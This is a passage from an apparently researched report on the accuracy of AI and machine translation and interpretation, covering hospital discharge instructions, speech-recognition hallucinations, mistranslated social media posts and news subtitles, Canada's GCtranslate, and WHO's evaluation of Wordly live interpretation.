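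The best result for a language model is in Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 randomly chosen instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations on five measures, with averages from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer marked one translation as substandard because it used *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team later accepted the term, one of several that Spanish speakers use.

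That leaves no unacceptable translations in 100. The true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would matter in a hospital that discharges thousands of people. The team had also refined its instructions to the model using earlier batches, and didn't have professionals translate the same texts for comparison.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate as of September 2024. Professional medical translators scored four short instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The overall averages were close: 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. The translators found potentially harmful errors in the Copilot and Google Translate translations but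 none in ChatGPT-4's.

Whether none of the errors were harmful depends on what counts as harm, though. In the Albanian instructions for a pregnant woman with bleeding, ChatGPT-4 left out "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", so she might have thought a result about her baby was about herself. In the same instructions, Google Translate translated "dates" as appointments, but the word probably referred to how far along the pregnancy was.

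### Compared with professional translators

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. The researchers had a machine and professionals each translate 34 real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into four languages, then split the results into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a machine or a professional had translated it. The table gives the share of sections with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

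| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, machine translation matched the professionals section by section, but for whole instructions the gap was eight documents against four, which could be chance. Almost none of the machine's Somali translations were safe to hand out. More than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions contained an error that the scorers thought could affect care, so paying for human translation doesn't guarantee error-free instructions.

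One machine translation used "test tube" for a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose into the stomach. The instruction was for families to make sure the tube was in the right place before each feeding. Martos and colleagues print "nasogastric" in brackets, so the original may well have had the abbreviation "NG", which would have given the system little information about the meaning. A parent looking for a test tube might never make the check, and if the feeding tube has slipped into the airway, food can enter the lungs.

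Another translation dropped a line telling patients who felt unwell to take their rescue medicine. The remaining text described feeling unwell but gave no advice about what to do, and nothing in it would look wrong to a parent.

The machine translations in Seattle came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, not a language model. The hospital's language staff had preferred it in a small trial, and its computing staff worried that a language model would hallucinate, meaning produce content with no basis in the original. That caution may have been a mistake, given how well language models did in Boston and in the other Massachusetts test, but nobody has run both kinds of system on the Seattle texts. The Vietnamese results show how much the texts and judges matter. Wu and colleagues had found no harmful Vietnamese errors from any of their three tools, including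 Google Translate, on four instructions a physician had written for the study. The Seattle instructions were documents staff had given to families, and the longest ran to 1,177 words.

There is still a strong practical argument for machine translation, because a professional translation takes days at most hospitals and patients need their instructions before they leave. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got their instructions in that language. The Spanish results look very good compared with no translation at all. The Somali results don't, because a patient with a bad Somali translation may think they have understood the instructions, while a patient with English ones knows they need help reading them.

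### Conversations

Translation of medical conversations is harder to test, and the studies disagree more. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared certified interpreters with an app built by their university. Actors' scripts covered three ear, nose and throat appointments in English and Spanish, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings without being told which were which. The interpreters averaged 4.82 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, and the app averaged 4.70. The interpreters averaged 4.86 for fluency, and the app averaged 3.72.

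The app kept the meaning about as well as the interpreters did but sounded stilted, which is the reverse of the usual worry about AI translation. The clinicians were also less confident about using it with patients, perhaps because of its robotic voice, which may have revealed which recordings came from the app. Their ratings agreed only modestly with one another. The bigger limitation is the script, because people reading prepared lines don't trail off or change direction mid-sentence.

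*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with interpreters on real doctors' speech. The team took 14 passages from recorded appointments, averaging 78.5 words and full of "um" and "ah". In early 2026, a researcher read each passage to Google Translate's voice mode, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated all the results back into English, and an experienced clinician decided which errors mattered medically.

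| Language | App: clinically wrong, of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The study doesn't specify whether the app or an interpreter made one of the serious errors it gives as an example. The doctor said "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", which was translated as "If you don't have a headache every morning." The translation dropped the word "even" and lost the doctor's point that headaches made no difference. The original applies every morning, while the translation seems to add a condition, so the two aren't quite the direct opposites the study calls them. If the doctor was talking about a daily medicine, a patient might skip it whenever they had a headache.

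The sample is small, and some of its numbers are odd. In Burmese and Swahili, the clinician found more passages clinically wrong than the researchers had found linguistically wrong. Back-translation can also add mistakes. The interpreters had taken four-week courses and none held the main national certification, so they don't represent the top of the profession. The results for Amharic also suggest that one interpreter having a bad day could change the figures a lot. Still, a gap of 28 to 4 is too large for these limitations to explain.

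It might not apply to language models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* had medical interpreters rate translations of a selection of the 2,450 exchanges in transcripts of 20 real outpatient appointments. ChatGPT's median score was 5 out of 6, while Google Translate and UD Talk, a speech app, each had a median of 2. The systems worked from word-for-word transcripts, so the test covers messy spoken language but not speech recognition errors.

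### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognition can write down sentences that nobody spoke, which is worse than mishearing. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak or understand language. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that weren't in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions, or roughly 50 clips, harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

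*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper was more likely to invent text when the audio contained long pauses. Whisper writes word by word, as a translation model does, so during a silence it can produce fluent text that no one spoke. Patients pause when they are in pain or looking for a word, and everyone pauses while waiting for an interpreter.

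Later researchers have tested Whisper on recordings with no speech, where any text it produces is invented. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The text was often a stock phrase of the kind found in subtitles, and they compiled a list of the most common ones for a program to remove. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on another set of recordings. They cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% from retraining a small part of the model, with no loss of accuracy on real speech.

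Other recognisers have the same problem as Whisper. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer ones, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of files of noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. These rates are weak evidence of how often a recogniser invents something in an ordinary appointment, where people are talking most of the time. The results suggest that developers can fix much of the problem but that many haven't done so.

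*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can usually recognise an invented passage when the recording contains speech. That is true of a typist who understands the recording, but a doctor who speaks no Vietnamese and relies on AI interpretation hears the invented sentence in clear English and has good reason to think the patient said it.

Errors in the conversation can also end up in the patient's file. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five appointments in which a human interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. Two AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and write the medical notes, reproduced 55% and 60% of the mistakes. In one scene the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter left out the black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The patient answered no, and both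 scribes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, although the interpreter had never asked about them.

In another scene, the doctor said to take a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote "six". The study doesn't count this as a carried-over error, and the notes correctly record what the doctor said. But anyone who later checked them to find out why the patient had taken too much would conclude that the patient had ignored the advice.

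### The US rule on human review

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions. Hospitals must also offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one for a conversation.

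Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed the rule on the basis of studies whose error rates the department called "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That description no longer fits Spanish, but it fits the Somali results from Seattle very well. The rule treats all languages the same. A rule that distinguished between them would be closer to the evidence, but someone would have to revise it with every new model.

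*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) describes some gaps in the rules. The department declined to require human review of every machine translation, or to require hospitals to tell patients when they use one. In a December 2024 letter, it said that in an emergency the review could follow "as soon as practicable", and that patients should be warned about possible errors. Nguyen also thinks the rules leave it unclear whether AI can interpret conversations. Review makes sense for a document, but a reviewer can't correct a spoken sentence before the patient hears it.

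The requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* on eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin, which cover language.

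A second change, which may matter more in practice, came in July 2026, when HHS stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law that also protects people with limited English. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so the Section 1557 requirement stands. But hospitals that hand out bad Somali translations are rarely trying to discriminate, so patients now have one less law to rely on.

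Some states are adding their own rules. California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients if no human has reviewed them, and in May 2026 its Senate was considering a bill under which AI without human review wouldn't count as a qualified translator or interpreter. Human review also assumes that the reviewer reads both languages. A later section describes an experiment on which errors physicians can catch when they don't read both.

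### From hospitals to diplomacy

The differences between languages should carry over to diplomatic text, because hospitals and embassies can buy the same systems. A foreign ministry that had good results with Spanish would know very little about how well the same system translates Somali or Burmese. Errors like the one with "hold" should occur too, because diplomats also give ordinary words professional meanings. To "table" a proposal, for example, means to put it forward in Britain and to set it aside in the United States. Dropping "even" would matter just as much in a warning about what one country will do if another moves its ships. Speech recognisers can invent text during any silence, including a pause in negotiations.

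Longer documents are also more likely to contain an error. In Seattle, 7% of the Spanish sections had a serious error, compared with 24% of the complete instructions. Half of those instructions were no longer than 243 words.

The percentages from these hospital studies don't carry over to diplomacy. Diplomats edit their texts far more carefully than a doctor at the end of a shift, which removes one of the main causes of error in the 2019 study. Many of their exchanges are also between languages with plenty of training text. For both reasons, a ministry might expect better results than a hospital. But a government that receives an odd sentence may decide that the other side meant it, whereas a patient can ask a nurse what it means. The studies also didn't look for slant or tampering.

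The harm ratings transfer least well to other settings, because clinicians judge only whether a mistake could affect someone's health. Martos and colleagues cite "excessive sleeping" for "lethargy" as an error with no clear effect on care. In a diplomatic note, a change of that size, such as from "concerned" to "alarmed", could alter the sender's message.

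## Public posts, news subtitles and government text

A public post or news subtitle can reach thousands of people, some of whom will know both languages. A mistake in one is therefore more likely to be noticed than a mistake in a hospital leaflet given to one family, who may not be able to read the original. It can still do harm before anyone notices it.

### A greeting in the West Bank

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Illit, the Israeli settlement where he worked. His caption was a colloquial Arabic greeting, *yusbihuhum*, roughly "good morning to them". The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Facebook's automatic translation gave "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement without first having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post.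 They released him a few hours later, when they realised the mistake. Facebook apologised to him and his family.

Arabic speakers talk and post in regional dialects, which have no fixed spelling, but most of the translated Arabic available for training is in the formal language of news reports and official documents. This greeting may hardly ever appear in such text. In Arabic script it differs by one letter from *yadhbahuhum*, "he slaughters them", so the system may have treated it as a form of a word more common in its training data. Facebook's apology didn't explain the error, so this cause is likely but unconfirmed.

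The photo made the mistranslated caption believable, because attackers in Jerusalem had driven construction vehicles into people before. The Israeli police could have checked the translation in minutes. Arabic was an official language of Israel at the time, and they had colleagues who could read the original, unlike the American troopers who relied on Google Translate at the roadside. It seems that no one who saw "attack them" thought to ask one of those colleagues.

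### A president's name in Burmese

On 17 January 2020, Xi Jinping began a state visit to Myanmar. Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's leader, published a statement about it in Burmese on her official Facebook page. Facebook's English translation repeatedly referred to the Chinese president as "Mr Shithole". A headline in the Irrawaddy, a local news outlet, became "Dinner honours president shithole".

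The error was noticed on the second day of the visit, and Facebook fixed it and apologised by the end of that day, according to the Reuters report in DispatchLIVE's *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation*. Nobody established how long the error had been there. Facebook said its system didn't have Xi's name in its Burmese data and had guessed. Google's translation didn't contain the same error.

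The guess had a basis in the sound of Xi's name. Julian Wheatley, who looked at the Burmese text for *President Shithole*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, worked out that it reads something like "shi kyin phyin". Three Burmese syllables that sound much like this mean "shit", "excrement" and "anus". Wheatley still found the explanation a bit far-fetched, because those syllables don't normally combine into a word.

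It is less far-fetched given that these systems process text in fragments. Burmese doesn't put spaces between all its words, so an unknown name looks like a run of ordinary syllables. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example from Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A university poster invited new and old teachers and students to come and eat in a new dining hall. The last character of "teachers and students" and the first character of "come" together form a word meaning "during one's lifetime". ChatGPT divided the sentence in the wrong place and produced "Welcome new teachers to dine before they pass away".

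According to Facebook, the system guessed because Xi's name was missing from its data, but the problem went beyond that name. When the company tested similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi", they produced the same obscenity. Adding Xi's name to the data would fix only that name. The system could still guess wrongly at the name of a newly appointed minister or a small island, and most such errors would be harder to notice because they wouldn't be obscene.

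### Obvious errors and believable ones

"Mr Shithole" misled hardly anyone because it was so obviously wrong. Even readers who knew no Burmese could tell that Suu Kyi's office would never call a guest that on its official page, and they knew who the text meant because only one president was visiting. "Attack them" is a much more dangerous error, because some people do post threats and the police were looking for such posts.

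Screening posts for threats also makes a rare translation error much more common among the posts that police read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they screen a million translated posts. Ten contain real threats, all translated correctly, and the system mistranslates one harmless post in 50,000 as a threat. Police see about 30 apparent threats, 20 of which are mistranslations. Two out of three suspects have made no threat, even though the system avoided this error in 99.998% of the harmless posts. An intelligence service that searches foreign messages for signs of an attack would face the same problem.

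Translation errors can also hide real threats. In 2018 Facebook temporarily switched off its Burmese translation after Reuters found that it was producing bizarre results. It had translated a post advocating killing Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The sentence is obviously wrong, but someone checking English translations for violent posts would have little reason to stop at it. Facebook was already failing to deal with hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army had driven out in large numbers the year before.

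Wang considers fluent errors more dangerous than clumsy ones. The mistranslated greeting and the obscene name both read as good Hebrew or English, but only the greeting fits that view, because the name's content revealed the error. Wang's evidence comes from news stories and individual examples, so it can't show how often people miss fluent errors.

Clumsy errors can also get through if the person publishing the text can't read it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Australian government tweeted a Chinese version of "Information in your language" that meant something like "Use your language supplied information". Chinese speakers saw at once that it was ungrammatical, but the officials who posted it presumably couldn't read Chinese and so didn't notice.

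### The islands in NHK's subtitles

Japan controls a group of uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that China also claims. Japan calls them the Senkaku Islands and China calls them the Diaoyu Islands, so choosing a name can amount to taking a side. On 10 February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ran an English-language report on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. An NHK employee noticed that some of the Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands" (The Japan News, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report*, 2025).

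NHK shut down the whole subtitle service that day and announced the decision two days later. According to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), the service generated English subtitles from the audio of live broadcasts, then used Google's AI to translate them into ten languages. (The Japan News reports nine.) The subtitles appeared in real time, so editors could not correct them first.

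The greeting and Xi's name were probably rare or missing in Facebook's data, but NHK's system had the opposite problem. Chinese writers nearly always call the islands Diaoyu, so a model trained on Chinese text and on paired English and Chinese texts will learn to translate "Senkaku Islands" as the Chinese name. In the first section's formula, the source text and fluency both favour "Diaoyu". More training data of the same kind would only reinforce this. Both names also refer to the same islands, so an automatic score might not penalise the translation at all.

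The translation was still unfaithful, because it replaced Japan's name for the islands with the name China uses to claim them. Neither government would write "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which combines China's name with Japan's claim that the islands belong to one of its prefectures. If a system consistently makes this substitution, that is a form of slant.

A list of approved names could fix most of this, as long as someone thinks of every disputed place in advance. It would also need exceptions. If an NHK report quotes a Chinese official who said "Diaoyu", translating it as "Senkaku" would be unfaithful, so the system would have to recognise who was speaking.

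Chinese viewers were unlikely to notice the error because the subtitles used the name they expected. The employee noticed it because they knew which name NHK wanted to use. The service had been running since 2020, and the islands are often in the news, so the Chinese name may well have appeared before without anyone at NHK noticing.

NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said the problem of "unstable translations" had become apparent and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system. NHK also had reason to be sensitive because, in August 2024, a Chinese announcer on its radio service had departed from the script to say that the islands were Chinese territory. The announcer deliberately stated what the subtitles implied by default. But closing the service over two Chinese words also took subtitles away from viewers who relied on them in Ukrainian or Portuguese.

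### Canada's GCtranslate

Federal employees use GCtranslate, the Canadian government's own AI translation tool, mostly to translate between English and French. On 3 November 2026, the technology news site MobileSyrup reported that the tool had made a large number of errors in its first six months (*The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes*). Those six months seem to start with the government-wide launch on 30 April 2026, because a prototype had been in use since June 2025.

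The government's own training material suggests how such errors happen. *GCtranslate*, a slide presentation by Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs both the tool and the federal Translation Bureau, lists "Bin" translated as *Poubelle* among its example errors. *Poubelle* is correct for a rubbish bin, so the original presumably meant another kind of bin, such as a storage container. The hospital translations of "hold" went wrong in the same way. Labels and table headings are particularly difficult because there may be no surrounding text to show which meaning is intended.

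Canada is otherwise close to a best case for AI translation. An enormous amount of text has been translated between English and French, and the developers trained the tool only on material from the Translation Bureau, whose professional translators know the government's terminology. That training should help with official titles and Canadian usage, but it can't resolve which bin somebody means.

The number of errors is hard to interpret without knowing how much the tool translates and how serious the errors are. In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) reported that the tool had translated over 300 million words. If it made one critical error per million words, it would have made about 300 critical errors.

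The department has also reported that over 90% of the prototype's users were satisfied, and it warns them to review the output carefully. Neither the satisfaction rate nor the warning gives much assurance of faithfulness if the users read only one of the two languages.

The slides advise employees to think about the consequences of an error, and to consider using the Translation Bureau if one could endanger someone's health or lead to a lawsuit. They class laws, Cabinet documents, speeches and everything for public release as risky, and informal emails, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings as suitable for AI. The division is sensible on the whole, but minutes seem out of place on the safe list because they record who agreed to what. If the translation drops a "not", a refusal could become a commitment that people later act on.

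Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a message to the agency's staff, gives similar advice. It strongly recommends consulting the Bureau about high-visibility text or text where errors could affect safety. Consultation isn't required, so the decision rests with an employee who may be in a hurry.

The main argument for GCtranslate is that employees were already using worse tools. In *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a recorded talk from the Canada School of Public Service, Zepporah Toh, a senior director at the department, says staff who didn't want to wait days or weeks for a translation were pasting government text into free websites. In the UK, too, at least a third of 2,520 public service professionals had used machine translation at work, according to a 2024 survey cited by Wang. Of all those surveyed, 72% said workplace training had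 never mentioned it.

Toh also says the team had to deliver the tool quickly and didn't have time for all the usual approval steps. Starting with a small version and improving it is a reasonable way to build software, but it works best when users report what goes wrong, and they can't report translation errors they can't see.

The number of professionals who could find those errors is falling. The Translation Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years as people retire or resign, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The bureau's business plan cites falling demand as departments turn to free websites and AI. A public service union replied that over 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers suffer most when quality declines. The union represents the people whose jobs are at stake,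 but its point about who receives the errors is hard to dispute. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, thinks AI can be useful for translation if a qualified professional is involved.

### Effects on relations between governments

None of the four cases caused documented diplomatic harm. The best-documented harm is to the Palestinian worker, who spent several hours in custody. Haaretz treated his arrest as a police blunder, and it didn't become a dispute between governments.

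The Xi translation was the most likely to have caused offence. China's foreign ministry declined to comment, and the New York Times, as quoted by Language Log, found no mention of it on major Chinese news sites or social media, apparently because of censorship. Officials may have been angry in private, but the visit still produced dozens of agreements. It probably helped that the Burmese original was correct and the insult came from an American company's software, so nobody could seriously blame Suu Kyi. Facebook had reason to apologise quickly because China was its second-largest source of revenue, even though the mainland blocked the site.

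In NHK's case, the reports mention no protest from Tokyo or Beijing. The subtitles could do harm if somebody quoted them as a sign that Japan's public broadcaster accepts China's name for the islands, but there is no report that anyone did.

Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended Canada's trade talks with the United States in August 2026 and accused American negotiators of trying to restrict protections for Canadian language and culture. The union called it hypocritical to defend French abroad while cutting translation at home. This argument is about the politics around GCtranslate, and The Canadian Press doesn't connect any mistranslation to the breakdown of the talks.

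These cases can't show how much damage a similar error would do in a confidential exchange. Arabic speakers could read the worker's greeting for themselves, and Burmese speakers could compare Suu Kyi's statement with the English, but a private message between two ministries has no outside readers who could check it.

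## The World Health Organization's test of AI interpretation

At large international meetings, interpreters translate each speech as the speaker gives it. Interpreters are expensive, and departments of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, asked whether AI interpretation could keep meetings multilingual when money was short. WHO's interpreters reviewed a few meetings that had already used it and found the quality too low. They then tested one tool, Wordly, in all six of WHO's official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The 2025 *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* gives the score for every speech. Most of the people who judged the translations could also understand the original, unlike a driver at the roadside or a patient at home.

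### Ninety interpretations

The team wanted a single tool that turned speech in one language into speech in another. They left out Interprefy because the World Trade Organization had recently assessed it, and KUDO, the only other candidate that met their conditions, didn't respond to their request for a test. Consultants reviewing WHO's language services considered Wordly the top provider.

The testers chose 18 speeches, three in each language, from the May 2024 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. The speeches averaged a little under three minutes. Wordly interpreted each one into the other five languages, which made 90 interpretations. For 12 speeches, the testers specified the language in advance. They played the other six, one per language, as a single series, and Wordly had to detect each language itself.

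WHO interpreters and translators did the grading, helped by one current and one former teacher of interpretation from the University of Geneva. They scored each segment of one or two sentences as good (1), poor (0.5) or unacceptable (0). They judged only content, unless bad wording or delivery affected the meaning. The pass mark was 75%, and an interpretation rated poor in every segment would score 50%.

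Graders also counted "reputational risks", meaning passages that could ridicule a speaker or country, cause a diplomatic problem or disrupt the meeting. A single such passage was supposed to fail the whole interpretation.

### The scores

The 90 scores averaged 46% and ranged from 5% to 83%. Only the French interpretation of Australia's speech scored above 75%. Every interpretation, including that one, contained at least one reputational risk, so none passed under WHO's rule. The graders counted 228 risks, with as many as nine in one speech.

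WHO also gives averages by language, from 54% for speeches in English down to 36% for speeches in French. These averages depend heavily on which three speeches the testers picked, as a selection of the results shows:

| Speech | Language | Words per minute | Contains figures | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | English | 143 | No | 65% | 53–83% |
| Spain | Spanish | 185 | No | 65% | 57–73% |
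| Haiti | French | 147 | No | 60% | 48–69% |
| Russia | Russian | 122 | Yes | 52% | 20–71% |
| Colombia | Spanish | 136 | No | 34% | 17–54% |
| Senegal | French | 176 | Yes | 25% | 7–31% |
| DR Congo | French | 172 | Yes | 22% | 5–39% |
| Uzbekistan | Russian | 123 | Yes | 17% | 13–22% |

Wordly interpreted Haiti's French quite well and Senegal's very badly, so French itself was probably not the problem. Speed wasn't the main problem either, since Spain's delegate spoke fastest of all 18 and had one of the two best averages, while Uzbekistan's delegate spoke at a moderate pace and had the worst.

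The three speeches that scored highest contained no figures. WHO calls figures "a major stumbling-block" and says many were interpreted wrongly, especially dates and numbers with a lot of zeros. Colombia's speech also had no figures and scored badly, but it was in the mixed-language series, which averaged 40% compared with 48% for the rest. With only 18 speeches and about a dozen features that might matter, the link between figures and low scores could also be chance.

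The number of reputational risks is a poor guide to quality. The French interpretation of Uzbekistan's speech scored 15% and had one risk, the same number as the interpretation of Australia's speech that scored 83%. Interpretations into English had the best average score but also the most risks, possibly because listeners can only take offence at sentences they understand.

### How the errors arose

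Wordly works in the usual three steps of speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. The graders couldn't see inside the system, so they had to guess from the output which step had failed. All five translations of a speech depend on recognising the same words, so a mistake that appears in every language probably began with speech recognition.

In every language, Wordly replaced "Greece" and "Haiti" with the similar-sounding "Chris" and "Heidy". It also turned a Chinese phrase that WHO translates as "stratified health" into "airplane health" in every language. The speaker probably used *fēnjí* ("tiered"), which sounds much like *fēijī* ("airplane"). A human interpreter who misses a president's name can say "the president" instead, but Wordly output whatever name it had recognized.

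The most serious error was in Spain's statement, which referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas. In the Arabic audio, "Hamas" became "Ifer", which means nothing. In Wordly's written transcript, it became the United States, so readers could have concluded that Spain was accusing the US of terrorism. WHO blames speech recognition for similar errors with names but doesn't identify the step that failed here. The mismatch between the text and the audio suggests that more than one thing went wrong.

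An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%", but in the French and Russian versions it had fallen "to about 70%". If 100 mothers died before, about 30 die now according to the original, but about 70 according to the translations. WHO lists this error under complex grammar, which it associates with the translation step. The wrong version is believable, so a delegate who heard it would have no reason to question it.

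In another speech, the French word for hepatitis became "Ebola" in Arabic. WHO doesn't suggest a cause, but translation is a more likely one than speech recognition, because the two words don't sound much alike in French and WHO reports the error only in Arabic. A health minister listening in Arabic might have thought that the speaker's country had an Ebola outbreak.

Bangladesh's delegate finished with "Joy Bangla", a national slogan that means roughly "Hail Bengal". Wordly treated it as the name of the meeting's chair and, in languages with grammatical gender, referred to him as a woman. WHO attributes the error to translation. Wordly had told the team that they couldn't train the tool, so WHO couldn't teach it the slogan or the names of countries.

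Wordly also lagged, sometimes starting more than 32 seconds after the speaker, whereas human interpreters usually stay within five. Speakers in this test said 60 to 100 words in 32 seconds. Because of this delay, Wordly didn't always interpret the last sentences of a speech, where a delegate may put a request or a warning. The delay could also affect a decision. If the chair asks for objections and waits ten seconds, someone listening 32 seconds behind will hear the question after the chair has closed the matter.

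### How much the test proves

WHO chose the speeches for their difficulty. Thirteen of the 18 had many figures, 13 had many cultural references and only one was slow. AI interpretation would probably score above the 46% average at a routine staff meeting. But these were real speeches from WHO's Assembly, and a tool for such meetings would have to handle them.

A bigger weakness is that nobody graded human interpreters on the same speeches. Professionals had presumably interpreted them at the Assembly, so the team could have scored those recordings by the same rules. Human interpreters also leave things out when a delegate reads at 185 words a minute. Wordly would look very poor if the professionals had averaged 95%, but an average of 70% would make the pass mark look unreasonable.

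The graders also had reasons to be hard on Wordly. They knew that a machine had produced the output, that such machines could threaten their jobs, and that consultants were already reviewing their department. A hostile grader might give a clumsy sentence 0 instead of 0.5, and WHO doesn't report how closely the graders agreed. But hostility can't explain errors such as translating Greece as "Chris". The graders also credited Wordly with coping with fast speech and with better delivery than other platforms, though they found its voice extremely monotonous.

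For some speeches, no grader knew both languages, so the graders compared Wordly's output with an English translation of the original. A mistake in that translation could make a correct interpretation look wrong or hide an error. For one Chinese speech, graders who knew no Chinese judged only whether the output made sense. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would have got full marks, so the speech's five scores don't measure faithfulness. They averaged 35%, and leaving them out would raise the overall average by less than a point.

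The results also come from one product, tested at one time. According to WHO, another international organisation tested KUDO and reached very similar conclusions, but WHO doesn't name the organisation or give the scores from its test.

### Comparisons with human interpreters

*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI interpreting of the same event, which WHO's test did not do. At the University of Warsaw in June 2025, two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two master's students and two leading AI systems all interpreted a live event with an opening speech in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English, and questions and answers in both languages.

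The accredited interpreters made the fewest errors, followed by the students, who hadn't yet qualified, and then the commercial AI systems. The AI systems' errors were also more often serious enough to distort the meaning. As in WHO's test, the systems misheard words and got genders wrong, but they also read out punctuation marks and switched languages at random. The comparison covered only one event in one language pair.

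Matsushita tested how well 56 journalists understood a press conference about climate. One group listened through professional interpreters and the other through KUDO's AI. On the questions that followed, the interpreter group averaged 4.5 out of 10 and the AI group averaged 3.7. The AI group answered "Don't know" 17.9% of the time, which is at least safer than a confident wrong answer. They also found the AI's flat voice tiring because it didn't stress the important points.

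With so few people, some of that gap could be chance. The journalists who had professional interpreters also scored below half marks, so 3.7 out of 10 is less bad than it sounds on its own. WHO's 46% likewise needs to be compared with a score for human interpretation.

A test in a mock courtroom seems at first to contradict WHO's results. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, report that an AI system interpreting between English and Romanian was between 87.6% and 93.6% accurate. They used a scoring method that deducts 1 point for a serious error, 0.5 for a standard one and 0.25 for a minor one, and then divides by the number of words:

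$$\text{accuracy} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{error points}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

A speech with one serious error in every 20-word sentence would score 95% by this formula but could score zero by WHO's method, because every segment might be unacceptable.

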